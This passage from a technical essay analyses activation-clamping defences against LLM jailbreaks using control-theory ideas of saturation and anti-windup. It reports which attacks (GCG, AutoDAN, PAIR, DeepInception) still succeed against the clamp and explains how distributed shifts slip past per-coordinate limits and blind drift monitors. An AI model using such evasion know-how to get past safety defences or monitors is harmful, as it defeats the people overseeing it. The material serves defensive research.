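using harmful requests with a suffix produced by GCG, an attack that searches for a string of tokens that makes the model comply. The search settled on layers 5 and 12 in Vicuna-7B, 2 and 12 in Llama 2 7B, 2, 11 and 14 in Vicuna-13B, and 5 and 14 in the small model Qwen 1.5 0.5B. Gao and colleagues see this as confirmation that low and middle layers are the most vulnerable. It is weak confirmation, because the search started with layers 2 and 12 switched on, and for Llama 2 it ended exactly there.

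They report an average defence success rate of over 98% and a change in general ability of less than 2%. The table gives the percentage of requests refused in their main test, which used 50 harmful requests. Besides GCG, they tested three attacks: AutoDAN, which evolves readable prompts; PAIR, which uses another model to rewrite the request; and DeepInception, which hides the request in a layered story.

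| Attack | Vicuna-7B, no defence | Vicuna-7B, clamped | Llama 2 7B, no defence | Llama 2 7B, clamped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GCG | 4 | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| AutoDAN | 6 | 44 | 98 | 100 |
| PAIR | 30 | 76 | 72 | 92 |
| DeepInception | 10 | 58 | 74 | 100 |

The 98% figure fits only Llama 2, which already refused most of these attacks. Vicuna-7B averaged about 70% over the four attacks, with a perfect score only against GCG, the type used to tune the defence. AutoDAN also often succeeded against the other Vicuna and Qwen, which refused 74% and 36% of its attacks when clamped. In a larger test with 520 requests, the average was 86.5%, but only 21% of AutoDAN attacks failed. Gao and colleagues suggest that the boundary is less clear in models with little safety training, which are also the models that most need a defence.

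The 2% figure refers to the quality of answers to 1,000 ordinary instructions. GPT-4o mini scored the answers from 1 to 5, and Vicuna-7B's average rose from 3.279 to 3.332, which is probably noise. This compares well with Intention Analysis, a defence that makes the model work out what the user wants before it answers, which blocked all four attacks on Vicuna-7B but lowered its score to 2.686.

A measurement by Gao and colleagues helps show whether attacks succeed because the clamp leaves states outside the intended region or because states inside it can still produce harmful answers. For each layer, they drew a ball around the centre of the harmful cluster, wide enough to hold 80% of the plainly harmful prompts. Fewer than 40% of jailbreak states lay inside the ball before clamping, and all of them did afterwards, but more than half of the AutoDAN attacks on Vicuna-7B still succeeded. As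 with activation capping, the state was where the designers wanted it and the model still gave harmful answers. The clamp may have moved the states there by shrinking every deviation from the mean, without restoring whatever normally makes the model refuse.

### What a box misses

When coordinates are correlated, a state can be outside the boundary even if each coordinate is in its normal range. The defence assumes this can't happen. Suppose two coordinates each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with a correlation of 0.9, so they usually rise and fall together. Limiting each to between −2 and 2 still allows the state (2, −2), which is far outside the normal pattern.

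| State | Inside the box? | Standard deviations from the mean, measured in the state's own direction |
|---|---|---|
| (1.8, 1.8) | yes | 1.8 |
| (1.8, −1.8) | yes | 8.0 |
| (2.5, 2.5) | no | 2.6 |

The box does not change the second state, even though it is highly abnormal because one coordinate is high while the other is low. It does change the third, which is only a little unusual. Tightening the limits enough to exclude the second state would also exclude many ordinary states like the first.

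The problem gets worse with more coordinates. With 4,096 independent coordinates, each with a standard deviation of 1, a box that leaves 99% of normal states unchanged must have limits about 4.7 standard deviations from the mean. If every coordinate then shifts by half a standard deviation, up or down in some fixed pattern, hardly any will cross its limit, but the projection onto the pattern's direction will move by 32 standard deviations. A limit on that projection would catch the shift. The chessboard trigger probably gets past its ceilings in much the same way.

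The effect of limiting each coordinate also depends on which axes the network uses. In the residual stream these are largely arbitrary, so the same limits would permit different states in an equivalent network with rotated axes. The axes are more meaningful just after a function such as ReLU, where Ranger, ReAct and the backdoor defences apply their limits.

A box is the right shape for hardware faults because a bit flip changes one number at a time, so the initial error lies along one axis, and it is usually harmless unless it is large. Random faults also don't adapt to the limits. A box works fairly well against backdoors whose triggers strongly excite a few units. It is a poor shape for jailbreaks, because the difference between a request the model refuses and one it answers is likely to be spread over many coordinates, and an attacker can keep trying prompts until one stays within all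 the limits. An ellipsoid fitted to the correlations between coordinates would exclude the state (1.8, −1.8) and keep (2.5, 2.5), but for a layer of Vicuna-7B it would require estimating about 8.4 million variances and covariances.

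## Saturation, windup and anti-windup in control theory

Every motor, valve and heater has limits, so control engineers had to deal with clamped signals long before anyone clamped a neural network. They learned that a limit can do disproportionate harm if another part of the system keeps working as though the limit were not there.

### The feedback loop

A feedback loop consists of a plant (the thing being controlled, such as a room), a sensor that measures its output, and a controller that sends commands to an actuator, such as a heater. The setpoint r is the output the operator wants. The controller calculates the error e = r − y, where y is the measured output, and computes the command u from the error.

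The simplest rule is proportional action, u = k_p · e. Take a toy plant whose output x follows

x ← 0.9x + 0.1u.

Under a constant command u, the output settles at u. With a setpoint of 0.5 and k_p = 4, it settles at 0.4, where the remaining error of 0.1 produces the command of 0.4 that holds it there. Raising k_p to 9 brings the output to 0.45, but with k_p above 19 the output swings more and more widely instead of settling.

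Integral action removes this offset by adding up the error over time. The sum stops changing only when the error is zero, so if the loop settles at all, it settles at the setpoint. Lawrence, Stewart and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal PID and Antiwindup Control Design as a Reinforcement Learning Problem*, write the standard industrial controller as

u(t) = k_p e(t) + k_i ∫ e dτ + k_d de/dt.

The three terms are proportional, integral and derivative action, hence the name PID. The last term responds to how fast the error is changing.

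### Saturation and the open loop

The saturation function, sat(u), gives the actuator's output for a command u. It is the hard clamp from earlier, with limits u_min and u_max, except that the actuator's physical limits impose it. Between the limits, the output equals the command, and above u_max it stays at u_max. The controller still receives sensor readings and adjusts its command, but while the command remains above u_max the adjustments don't affect the plant, so the loop is effectively open. If the error persists, the controller's integral term keeps growing, which engineers call windup.

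Suppose the toy plant has an actuator limited to between 0 and 1, and the controller uses integral action alone:

u ← u + (r − x), then x ← 0.9x + 0.1 · clip(u, 0, 1).

Both start at zero. The setpoint is 2 for 20 steps and then drops to 0.5. The output can never reach 2, because full power only takes it towards 1.

| After step | Setpoint during the step | Running sum u | Command applied | Output x |
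|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 2 | 28.8 | 1 | 0.88 |
| 40 | 0.5 | 19.9 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 60 | 0.5 | 10.0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 78 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 86 | 0.5 | −1.0 | 0 | 0.46 |

When the setpoint drops, the output is already too high, but the actuator stays at full power and the output keeps rising. The actuator begins to respond only when the sum falls below 1, which takes 58 steps. The output drops below 0.5 66 steps after the change. It would have taken 6 steps if the controller had switched the actuator off immediately.

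The delay occurs because only negative errors can reduce the sum, so the output has to stay too high for long enough to cancel almost all the error stored while it was too low. The error is at most about 0.5 in size during the discharge, so removing 27.8 units takes at least 56 steps. The delay grows in proportion to the length of the saturation. After 200 steps at a setpoint of 2, the discharge would take about 418 steps.

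Windup can also occur when the setpoint is reachable. With a setpoint of exactly 1 for the first 20 steps, the sum reaches 8.8, because the output approaches 1 slowly and the error accumulates in the meantime.

Integrators are the most familiar source of windup. *Simple yet Effective Anti-windup Techniques for Amplitude and Rate Saturation* (Sarhadi, 2026) states that slow or unstable modes can cause it too, and that windup can be defined more generally as an inconsistency between a controller's output and its internal state during saturation. For example, a sum that loses 1% of its value at each step is a slow mode rather than a true integrator, but under a constant error it still builds up to 100 times that error.

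### Stopping the sum or draining it

*Integrator Windup and How to Avoid It* (Åström and Rundqwist, 1989) describes several ad hoc schemes, then gives a general procedure that unifies them. The crudest scheme is to clip the integral term. Sarhadi reports that designers typically limit the term to 50% to 80% of the actuator's range.

Conditional integration instead skips the update to the sum, u ← u + e, when the command is already beyond a limit and the error would push it further out. The controller still adds errors of the opposite sign, so the sum can come back.

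Whether this rule works depends on which command it checks. In the toy loop, the first error is 2. If the rule checks the command that would result from the update, that command is 2, which is over the limit, so the rule skips the update. The command then stays at 0, the error stays at 2, and the plant never starts. Checking the current command avoids this deadlock, because the controller can then make the first update even though the result exceeds the limit.

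Back-calculation lets the sum run but feeds the actuator's shortfall back into it. Lawrence and colleagues trace the method to Fertik and Ross in 1967. In the form that Kumar and Ramadge (2021), in *DiffLoop*, use, the integral term I follows

I ← I + k_i · e + b · (sat(u) − u).

Inside the limits, sat(u) equals u and the extra term is zero, so the controller works as designed. Above the upper limit, the term is negative and reduces the sum. In the toy loop, the excess s = u − 1 follows s ← (1 − b)s + e while the actuator is at full power. If the error is constant, the excess levels off at e/b instead of growing without limit.

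The table compares the methods on the same sequence of setpoints. The step counts start when the setpoint drops.

| Controller | Sum when the setpoint drops | Steps until the sum is below 1 | Steps until the output is below 0.5 | Lowest output in the dip that follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 28.8 | 58 | 66 | 0.23 |
| Back-calculation, b = 0.1 | 12.4 | 13 | 20 | 0.29 |
| Conditional integration | 2.0 | 3 | 10 | 0.33 |
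| Back-calculation, b = 0.5 | 3.3 | 2 | 9 | 0.36 |
| Back-calculation, b = 1 | 2.1 | 1 | 7 | 0.37 |

The dip below 0.5 never disappears entirely, because a loop with integral action alone oscillates even with an unlimited actuator. Adding proportional action would damp the oscillation.

Values of b above 1 drain more than the excess, so the table is not a reason to make b as large as possible. In controllers with derivative action, a brief spike of sensor noise can also saturate the command and cause strong back-calculation to wrongly empty the integral. Designers usually express the strength of the correction as a tracking time, with a shorter time meaning a stronger correction. The manual of the simulation program 20-sim gives Åström's rule of thumb of choosing a tracking time between the controller's derivative time and its integral time.

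Kumar and Ramadge measured how much back-calculation reduces squared tracking error on simulated plants. With a hand-picked b, it cut the average squared error on test signals by 46% on one unstable plant, 15% on a stable one and 6% on another unstable one. These averages are rough because the errors varied widely between test signals. Tuning all the gains by gradient descent reduced the error further, but using a small neural network to adjust the gains at every moment gave almost no additional improvement.

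### The conditioning technique

A more complicated controller may have many internal quantities that can wind up, and it isn't obvious how much of the shortfall to feed to each. The conditioning technique in *Conditioning technique, a general anti-windup and bumpless transfer method* (Hanus, Kinnaert and Henrotte, 1987) sets these amounts with a formula. ("Bumpless transfer" is the related problem of switching between controllers without a jolt.) *Robust Control of a Multi-Axis Shape Memory Alloy-Driven Soft Manipulator* (Patterson, Sabelhaus and Majidi, 2021) gives the formula as follows, where v is the controller's internal state and v̇ is its rate of change.

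1. The original controller is v̇ = Av + Be, with command u = Cv + De.
2. Add a correction H(sat(u) − u) to the first equation.
3. Substituting for u gives v̇ = (A − HC)v + (B − HD)e + H · sat(u).
4. Choose H = BD⁻¹. Then B − HD is zero and the error drops out of the equation.

The internal state now depends on the command the actuator actually carried out, so error can no longer accumulate in it. When the actuator is within its limits, sat(u) = u, so the correction in step 2 is zero and the controller behaves as originally designed.

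For a controller with proportional and integral action, H equals k_i/k_p, which is back-calculation with the tracking time equal to the integral time. In the toy loop, each new error enters both the command and the sum immediately, so A, B, C and D are all 1 and H = 1. The technique therefore reproduces the last row of the table. Clipping the sum at 0 and 1 gives the same outputs, but only because this controller is a pure integrator. The formula requires D to be invertible, so the error must affect the command immediately and not only through the stored state.

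*A Unified Framework for the Study of Anti-Windup Designs* (1993) shows that all the linear, time-invariant anti-windup schemes known at the time are special cases of one structure, which is why several schemes coincide here. It also describes the usual approach, which is to design the controller as if there were no limits and then add a correction to reduce the limits' adverse effects. The framework leaves detailed stability analysis as a separate problem.

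Later methods put more weight on that problem. *A tutorial on modern anti-windup design* (Galeani, Tarbouriech and colleagues, 2009) presents two families, direct linear and model recovery anti-windup, and the conditions under which each guarantees stability and performance. In the common structure that Sarhadi describes, the correction contains a model of the plant, whose input is the difference between the requested and the actual command. The model estimates how far saturation has moved the plant from where it would otherwise be. Adding this estimate to the measured output removes most of the effect of saturation from the signal the original controller receives, and a second signal adjusts the command. These methods require a model of the plant and a harder design calculation, and many of them work only if the plant is stable by itself.

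### Unstable plants

In the toy loop, windup wasted time but the output eventually came down, because the plant is stable and drifts back by itself when the actuator is off. In an unstable plant, deviations grow unless the controller acts. Suppose

x ← 1.1x + sat(u), with limits of −1 and 1,

and the controller should bring x back to 0. Left alone, x grows by a tenth at each step. At x = 5 the growth is 0.5, so full reverse power reduces x, and at x = 9.9 it still does, just. At x = 10.1 the growth is 1.01 and the actuator can take away only 1. From there x increases for ever, whatever the controller does.

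Stein (2003), the published version of the 1989 lecture *Respect the Unstable*, gives the general argument. Along an unstable eigenvector, the plant's deviations grow in proportion to their size, but the actuator can push back with only limited force. Beyond some distance, the actuator can't stop the growth, so an unstable system with a bounded actuator can be stabilised only locally.

A control loop's region of attraction is the set of starting states from which it returns to its target. For this plant, the region can't extend beyond 10 on either side with any controller, and with a poor one it may be much smaller. Suppose x is 5 and windup holds the actuator at full power in the wrong direction. Over the next four steps, x rises to 6.5, 8.15, 9.97 and 11.96. A good controller could still return it to the target after the third step, but no controller could after the fourth. Anti-windup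 can bring the region of attraction closer to the limit set by the actuator, but it can't move that limit. Recovery is also slow near the edge, taking 49 steps from 9.9 compared with 8 from 5.

Stein's argument also covers rate limits, which are limits on how fast an actuator can move. A swing of amplitude A at frequency ω needs a peak rate of Aω. Sarhadi's simulated underwater vehicle has a rudder that turns at up to 30 degrees per second, so it can swing 5 degrees each way about once a second, but 20 degrees each way only about once every four seconds. The same controller may therefore work for small corrections and fail for large ones. In Sarhadi's test, all the controllers without protection became unstable. Two simple controllers with a single extra gain tracked the setpoint about as well as a method that optimises the command under the limits at every step.

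Stein simulated the X-29, a research aircraft so unstable that flying it by hand would be like balancing a one-foot stick. With rate limits included, the aircraft responded as expected to small commands. Larger commands saturated the rate, and increasing them slightly beyond that point made the aircraft diverge. In 1989, a prototype of another unstable aircraft, the Saab JAS 39 Gripen, crashed on landing. Official conclusions were still pending when Stein discussed the crash, but he cited media reports that the hardware had worked and that the control laws had become unstable when the control surfaces reached their rate limits.

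One way to stay inside the region of attraction is to restrict the setpoint. In *Design of Feedback Control Systems for Unstable Plants with Saturating Actuators*, Kapasouris, Athans and Stein (1988) compute the set of states from which the loop, without external input, would never command more than the actuator can deliver. Their reference governor, a filter placed before the controller, passes the setpoint unchanged while the state is well inside this set. At the boundary, it limits how fast the setpoint changes, just enough to keep the state inside. This makes the set forward invariant, so the actuator never saturates and windup cannot occur.

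The guarantee covers setpoints but not disturbances, so a strong enough gust can still saturate the actuator and destabilise an unstable plant. Kapasouris and colleagues therefore reserve part of the actuator's range for disturbances, and calculate how large a disturbance a given reserve can absorb. A larger reserve slows the aircraft's response to the pilot. The method also requires measurements of the plant's full state, which engineers often don't have.

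### Several commands at once

Plants with several actuators have a further problem because each actuator saturates separately. For example, a robot might have a motor on each side, where the sum of the two commands drives it forward and the difference turns it. The controller outputs (3, 1), a forward curve, but each motor is limited to between −1 and 1.

| Method | Command applied | Forward (sum) | Turn (difference) |
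|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | (3, 1) | 4 | 2 |
| Each command clipped | (1, 1) | 2 | 0 |
| Both divided by the larger | (1, 0.33) | 1.33 | 0.67 |

Clipping makes the robot drive straight ahead rather than turn more gently, so if the turn was meant to avoid a wall, the robot hits it. Kapasouris and colleagues point out that this distortion degrades performance beyond the slower response expected from limited actuators. It can also undo a controller's coordination of commands whose side effects are supposed to cancel.

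Patterson and colleagues dealt with saturation in a soft robot arm, which bends when current heats wires of shape-memory alloy. When any element of the command vector exceeds 1 in magnitude, they divide the whole vector by the largest magnitude, which preserves its direction. They use the conditioning technique to counter windup. They note that direction matters most for plants that respond much more strongly to some combinations of commands than to others, because a small unintended component along a strong combination can outweigh the intended effect. Their stability proof treats saturation as an uncertain element with known bounds. It covered proportional gains up to 2.0 at first, but only up to 0.5 once they allowed for errors in their model of the arm.

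When commands are scaled together, one excessive command weakens all the others. A command of (10, 0.5) becomes (1, 0.05), so the second actuator delivers a tenth of the commanded value even though it was never near its limit. If the plant's stability depends on the second command, clipping each command separately may be safer.

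## What can build up behind a clamp in a neural network

Windup requires an actuator with a limit, a persistent error, and a controller that accumulates that error. A clamp adds a limit to a neural network, but a forward pass has no obvious part that accumulates error.

In a control loop, actuator saturation limits what the controller can do to the plant, whereas a clamp limits the state of the plant itself, which here is the network. The software that applies the clamp can overwrite a hidden state with any value, so its actuator never saturates. A transformer also runs its layers once per token, in a fixed order, without comparing the activation's projection with a setpoint.

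The clamp is the part of the system most like a controller. A floor adds the current shortfall, which amounts to one-sided proportional action with a gain of 1. It stores nothing between layers or tokens, so it can't wind up. Any buildup must be in the residual stream, which sums the layers' outputs, or in the conversation, which carries earlier words and cached states forward.

### From layer to layer

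Suppose the projection is 12 before the first of four layers, and the floor is 10. The first three layers each lower the projection by 3, and the fourth raises it by 3. In the last column, the clamp limits only the copy that the next layer reads and leaves the stream unchanged.

| Layer | Writes | No clamp | Floor after layer 1 only | Floor after every layer | Floor on the copy only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
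| 1 | −3 | 9 | 10 | 10 | stream 9, copy 10 |
| 2 | −3 | 6 | 7 | 10 | stream 6, copy 10 |
| 3 | −3 | 3 | 4 | 10 | stream 3, copy 10 |
| 4 | +3 | 6 | 7 | 13 | stream 6, copy 10 |

A floor only after layer 1 adds 1, and the next two layers push the projection back down to 4. Floors after every layer add 1, 3, 3 and 0. These total 7, the difference between the clamped and unclamped results.

This is accumulation but not windup. With a floor after every layer, the positive write at layer 4 immediately raises the projection from 10 to 13, whereas in a wound-up loop it would first have to cancel the stored shortfall. The floor prevents windup by overwriting the running sum itself, much like the crude remedy of clipping the integral term. A floor on the copy allows windup. The stream sinks to 3 while the copy stays at 10, and after layer 4 it would take two more writes of +3 to raise the copy above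 10.

The example treats the writes as fixed. In a real network, each write depends on the state the layer reads, so a clamp also changes later writes, and some components may restore part of what the clamp removed.

The example suggests why Lu and colleagues had to cap several layers at once. They tried ranges of 4, 8 and 16 layers in Qwen and 8, 16 and 24 in Llama, and the middle width gave the best balance between safety and capability in both. Pressure from later layers would explain why narrow ranges have less effect. Another possible explanation is that they computed a separate axis for each layer, so a floor on one layer's axis may not hold on the next layer's, even if the next layer writes nothing. If the two axes have a cosine of 0.9, adding 10 along one adds only 9 along the other. Measuring how much each floor in the range adds would help to separate these explanations. Every floor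 would add a similar amount if the pressure were steady, as in the table, but the first floor would add most of the total if the pressure were weak.

### From token to token

A floor on the output of layer ℓ changes the input to layer ℓ + 1. By then the network has computed the current token's keys and values for layers 1 to ℓ. The table shows the effect on the cache when the floor binds on one token.

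| Cached keys and values | Does the floor change them? |
|---|---|
| Earlier tokens, all layers | No |
| Same token, layers 1 to ℓ | No |
| Same token, layers above ℓ | Yes |
| Later tokens, layers 1 to ℓ | Only if the floor changes the text |
| Later tokens, layers above ℓ | Yes, through attention to the changed entries |

If several layers are capped, ℓ is the lowest of them. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, ℓ was about 70% of the way up each model, so about 70% of the cache for a given text is the same as it would be without the floor.

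At the lowest capped layer, therefore, the projection before the floor acts is the same as in an unclamped network reading the same text. The shortfall there depends only on the text, so the cache can't make it grow in response to the clamp. If the conversation has drifted, the full drift reappears at that layer with each new token, and the floor has to remove it each time. If the operator switched the floor off at turn 20, the projection at that layer would immediately drop to the value the text produces, although the layers above would still attend to clamped entries in the cache.

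Attention also averages earlier values, whereas an integrator sums its inputs. A head's weights sum to 1, so its average can't lie further along any direction than the most extreme of those values. A thousand drifted tokens may hold the state in a drifted position more firmly than ten do, but they can't push it without limit.

Feedback can still occur through the text. A reply that sounds like a devoted companion may draw a more intimate message from the user, which lowers the projection of the next reply. This effect would build up over the conversation, but it would do so in the network's input, which a clamp on hidden states does not directly affect.

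### How much of a conversation carries over

For each model, Lu and colleagues took 15,000 user messages from their simulated conversations and turned each into a vector with a small embedding model. They fitted a linear regression to predict the projection of the model's next reply from these vectors. The message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variance in the projection, but only 10% of the variance in the change from the previous reply. They conclude that a model's position depends mostly on the latest message rather than on where it was before.

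A simple model gives the two figures for different amounts of memory. In it, the projection after turn t is x_t = φx_{t−1} + m_t, where m_t is the push from the latest message and φ is the share of the previous value that carries over. If the pushes are independent, a perfect reading of the message accounts for 1 − φ² of the variance in position and (1 + φ)/2 of the variance in the change.

| Share carried over, φ | R² for position | R² for change |
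|---|---|---|
| 0 (no memory) | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.95 |
| 1 (pure integrator) | falls towards 0 | 1.00 |

Lu and colleagues found that the user's message predicts the position of the model's reply well, but predicts the change from the previous reply badly. This is decent evidence against an integrator driven by the user's messages, because replies that accumulated the pushes from messages would show the opposite pattern.

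It is weaker evidence that the model has no memory, because an R² of 0.10 for the change doesn't fit any row. The messages are probably not independent. The regression pooled coding, writing, therapy and philosophy conversations. A message about a software bug predicts a high projection at every turn without predicting much change, so part of the 53% to 77% may reflect the kind of conversation rather than the latest message. Lu and colleagues also note that each message depends on the conversation so far, so it may carry information about earlier drift. A cleaner test would keep the last message fixed and replace the earlier turns.

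Other experiments also suggest that the influence of earlier turns fades. *DIAL* (2026), which trains a small adapter to steer a model at adjustable strength, combined ten separate requests into one conversation and kept all the replies in the context. Two methods that received the target concept only in the first turn scored 0.14 and 0.20 for it by turn 10, about the same as the unsteered model's 0.16. Even with the adapter steering every token, the score fell from 1.13 at turn 2 to 0.69 at turn 10, so constant steering had less effect as the conversation grew. However, the requests didn't encourage the concept, whereas a distressed user may reinforce a model's drift with every message.

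The correction's side effects could also persist in the text. Whenever a floor binds, it adds a multiple of the same vector, including anything irrelevant that the vector captures. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, built steering vectors from examples, about 90% of which came from one cluster of topics. A vector computed from differences between averages had a cosine of 0.85 with the topic's direction, and its steering score fell by 46% compared with balanced examples. Their method, which filters out variation that the target shares with other concepts, lost only 12%. It also kept a joint concept and fluency score of 80% in 20-turn conversations, while other steering methods drifted. They steered every token, so a floor that seldom binds should leave fewer side effects in the text.

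### Steering methods that contain an integrator

Some steering methods add up error explicitly, and for these the theory of windup applies more directly. PID Steering, the method of Nguyen and colleagues, treats the layers as time steps. At layer k, the error r(k) is the difference between the average hidden state over examples with the desired property and the average over examples without it. The steering vector is

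u(k) = K_p r(k) + K_i Σ r(j) + K_d (r(k) − r(k−1)), summed over layers j before k.

The sequential version steers the undesired examples at one layer, runs the next layer, measures the difference that remains, and continues upwards. This all happens while the vectors are being prepared. They stay fixed during a conversation, so the sum can't respond to anything the user writes or grow over a long chat.

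The case for the sum is that each layer adds new error. Nguyen and colleagues approximate each layer as linear near the desired examples, which gives

r(k+1) = A(k) r(k) − A(k) u(k) + w(k),

where A(k) is the layer's average response to a small change and w(k) is a disturbance from differences between the examples. With proportional action alone, a steady w leaves a permanent error, much like the continuing pressure in the four-layer example. They observed this in a pretrained Qwen2.5 3B and in a randomly initialised Llama 3 with 150 layers. In both, the error shrank and then levelled off above zero. Adding the sum removed the remainder, after an overshoot.

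Their stability result for proportional and integral action uses two bounds. M is the most any layer can amplify a change, and q < 1 bounds the size of A(k)(1 − K_p). They state that the error stays bounded under bounded disturbances if q + M·K_i < 1. For example, with M = 1 and K_p = 0.5, K_i must be below 0.5 to meet this condition.

The proof contains a sign error. It bounds the error and the sum with the matrix with rows (q, M·K_i) and (1, 1). For any positive K_i, this matrix has an eigenvalue above 1, so the bound grows instead of shrinking. The condition works if A is a constant positive number, but it can fail if a layer reverses the sign of a deviation. With A = −1, K_p = 0.5 and K_i = 0.1, the left-hand side of the condition is only 0.6, but the error eventually grows by about 6% per layer. Such layers may be rare, since Nguyen and colleagues report that the response along the main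 error direction was never negative in their experiments, but the theorem needs to assume that it is never negative.

PID Steering has no guard against windup, but it also sets no limit on the control signal u, so nothing saturates. The overshoot comes from the integral term's running sum alone. The derivative term is meant to dampen it, and in the paper's tests a large integral gain K_i did most harm when the proportional gain K_p was small. Windup would become possible if a designer capped the length of u and left the sum running. The integral and derivative terms add a fairly small benefit. On Gemma 2 2B, steering cut toxic completions from 4.17% to 0.68% with proportional action alone and to 0.51% with all three terms, and each steered figure varied by about 0.2 points between runs.

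Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *Right Token, Right Time*, add up error across tokens while the model writes. Their method, CLABS, decides for each token whether to add a fixed steering vector:

1. Project the hidden state onto the steering direction and express the result as ŝ, in standard deviations from its usual mean.
2. Compute the error e = s* − ŝ, where s* is the setpoint.
3. Update a leaky average of past errors, ē ← (1 − β)ē + βe.
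4. Compute the probability p = clip(p₀ + κ_p e + κ_i ē, 0, 1).
5. Steer the token with probability p.

The base rate p₀ keeps the share of steered tokens within a budget. With the paper's β of 0.2, the average covers roughly the last five tokens.

CLABS has the conditions for windup, a command that saturates and a memory of error, but no explicit guard against it. The leak in that memory prevents windup instead. Suppose the error is 2 for 100 tokens and then −1. A plain sum would reach 200 and need 200 tokens to return to zero. The leaky average can't exceed 2 and falls below zero after five tokens, however long the saturation lasted. However, the leak also leaves some error uncorrected. With made-up but permissible values for the model's response, the leaky term reduces the steady error by only 9%.

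Their stability theorem assumes that alignment follows ŝ_{t+1} = φŝ_t + c + g·m_t + noise, where c is a constant, m_t is 1 if the software steered token t and 0 otherwise, and g is the effect of steering on the next token. The loop is stable if 0 ≤ a < 1, where a = φ − gκ_p, and gκ_i < (2 − β)(1 + a)/β. With the gains they used, κ_p = 1 and κ_i = 0.2, the second condition only requires g to be below 45(1 + a), so the memory is unlikely to make the loop unstable. The first condition is stricter, since it requires g to be at most φ.

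The theorem also assumes that no clipping occurs in step 4, and Eshraghi and colleagues present it as a certificate for the linear model only. Clipping is probably common, because a change of one standard deviation in alignment moves the unclipped probability by about 1.04, which is more than the range from 0 to 1. If alignment is roughly normally distributed with its usual spread, the unclipped probability falls strictly between the limits on at most about 37% of tokens.

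The constant g is also doubtful. CLABS steers only at layer 16, and it reads the state there before steering. The reasoning about cached values then implies that steering one token can affect the next reading only by changing the text. If steering doesn't change which word the model chooses, the next reading is the same as it would have been without steering.

In an ablation on Gemma 2 2B, every version steered half the tokens. The toxicity score fell by 0.12 with random timing, by 0.21 with the current error alone, and by 0.24 with the memory added. Adding the memory improved the result by about as much as runs vary, so most of the benefit comes from reacting to the current token.

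Other methods include explicit guards against this build-up. Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Noise Out, Bias In*, freeze the accumulated error whenever their controller's command is clipped. Prokopiou, Vikatos and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, steer a model that composes music and limit the accumulated error itself to between −10 and 10. They accumulate error because their sparse autoencoder keeps only the 128 strongest features, so a weak push has no effect until it grows strong enough to be among them.

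With their settings, such a limit keeps the features from reaching the target. To raise the pitch, they use K_p = 1, K_i = 0.05 and a target of 2 for the strength of the chosen features. The steering strength settles at about 1.15. The sum can supply at most 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 of that, so an error of at least 0.65 must remain. A positive error keeps raising the sum until it reaches its limit. The integral term then adds a constant 0.5, and the features stay about a third below the target. This still helps, because proportional action alone gave an average strength of 0.66, which was too weak to pass the cut reliably.

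### Logging what the clamp removes

Back-calculation uses the actuator's shortfall, which Sarhadi calls the control deficiency. The exact counterpart for a clamp is the amount it adds to or removes from an activation on each token. The software has to compute this amount anyway and could store it instead of discarding it. What follows is a proposal that none of these papers tests on a clamp.

Suppose the floor is 10 and two conversations have these average projections before it acts:

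| Turn | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation A | 9.5 | 9.6 | 9.4 | 9.5 |
| Conversation B | 9.5 | 8 | 6 | 3 |

If the clamp raises the projection to its floor on every token, a probe that measures the projection after the clamp reads 10 throughout both conversations. The log shows corrections of about 0.5 per turn in conversation A, and of 0.5, 2, 4 and 7 over successive turns in conversation B. A drift monitor should therefore read either the state before the clamp acts or the log.

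The lowest clamped layer is the best place to log corrections, because the correction there measures how far the text alone would take an unclamped network. Corrections at the higher clamped layers measure how strongly the layers in between counteract the earlier clamping. A leaky average of the log, as in CLABS, would separate a sustained drift from a single odd token. Some correction is normal, since Lu and colleagues set their floor near the average for ordinary replies, so an alarm would have to compare the log with ordinary conversations rather than with zero.

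Back-calculation also uses the shortfall to reduce the stored error. In a chatbot, the error is stored in the conversation itself, which tightening the clamp would leave unchanged. If the corrections keep growing, the software could do the equivalent of back-calculation by shortening or summarising the old turns and recomputing the cache, or by passing the conversation to a person.

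## How the rest of the network compensates

Later layers can restore part of the effect that a clamp removes. Researchers call this compensation or self-repair. If it is strong, a clamp can hold the clamped quantity exactly at the limit and hardly change the network's behaviour.

Compensation is different from redundancy. Suppose two attention heads each add 0.5 to the logit of the same word, and a researcher removes one of them. If the other still adds 0.5, the logit falls by 0.5. The model may still choose the word, but only because it had more support than it needed. If the second head now adds 0.8, the logit falls by only 0.2, and the extra 0.3 is compensation. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define the quantity in this way:

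compensation = change in the logit − change in the removed head's direct contribution.

In the example, the difference is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. A component's direct contribution is the amount its output adds to the logit through the residual stream, without passing through any later component. A designer could predict a clamp's effect on the logits from the unclamped network if there were only redundancy, but with compensation the designer also has to know how later components respond.

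### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) reports compensation in GPT-2 Small, a model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. The researchers were tracing how the model completes sentences that name two people and then have one give something to the other. For example, "Mary" should complete "Mary and John went shopping, and John handed a drink to". The model scores the right name above the wrong one in over 99% of such sentences. Three "name mover" heads are mainly responsible, because they copy the right name to the output. The researchers replaced the outputs of all three with averages from sentences about unrelated names. To their surprise, the right name's lead fell by only 5%, because the rest of the network compensated for most of the loss.

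Other attention heads had started to supply the name, and the researchers called the eight most influential ones backup name movers. They guessed that the cause was dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so trains it to work without them.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured the same heads again. Removing the name movers reduced the lead from 2.57 to 2.29 logits, while the direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Freezing the backups at their original outputs as well reduced the lead by a further 0.57, which confirms that the rise in their output protects the answer. This further loss is only about half the size of the rise, probably because other components responded to the freezing.

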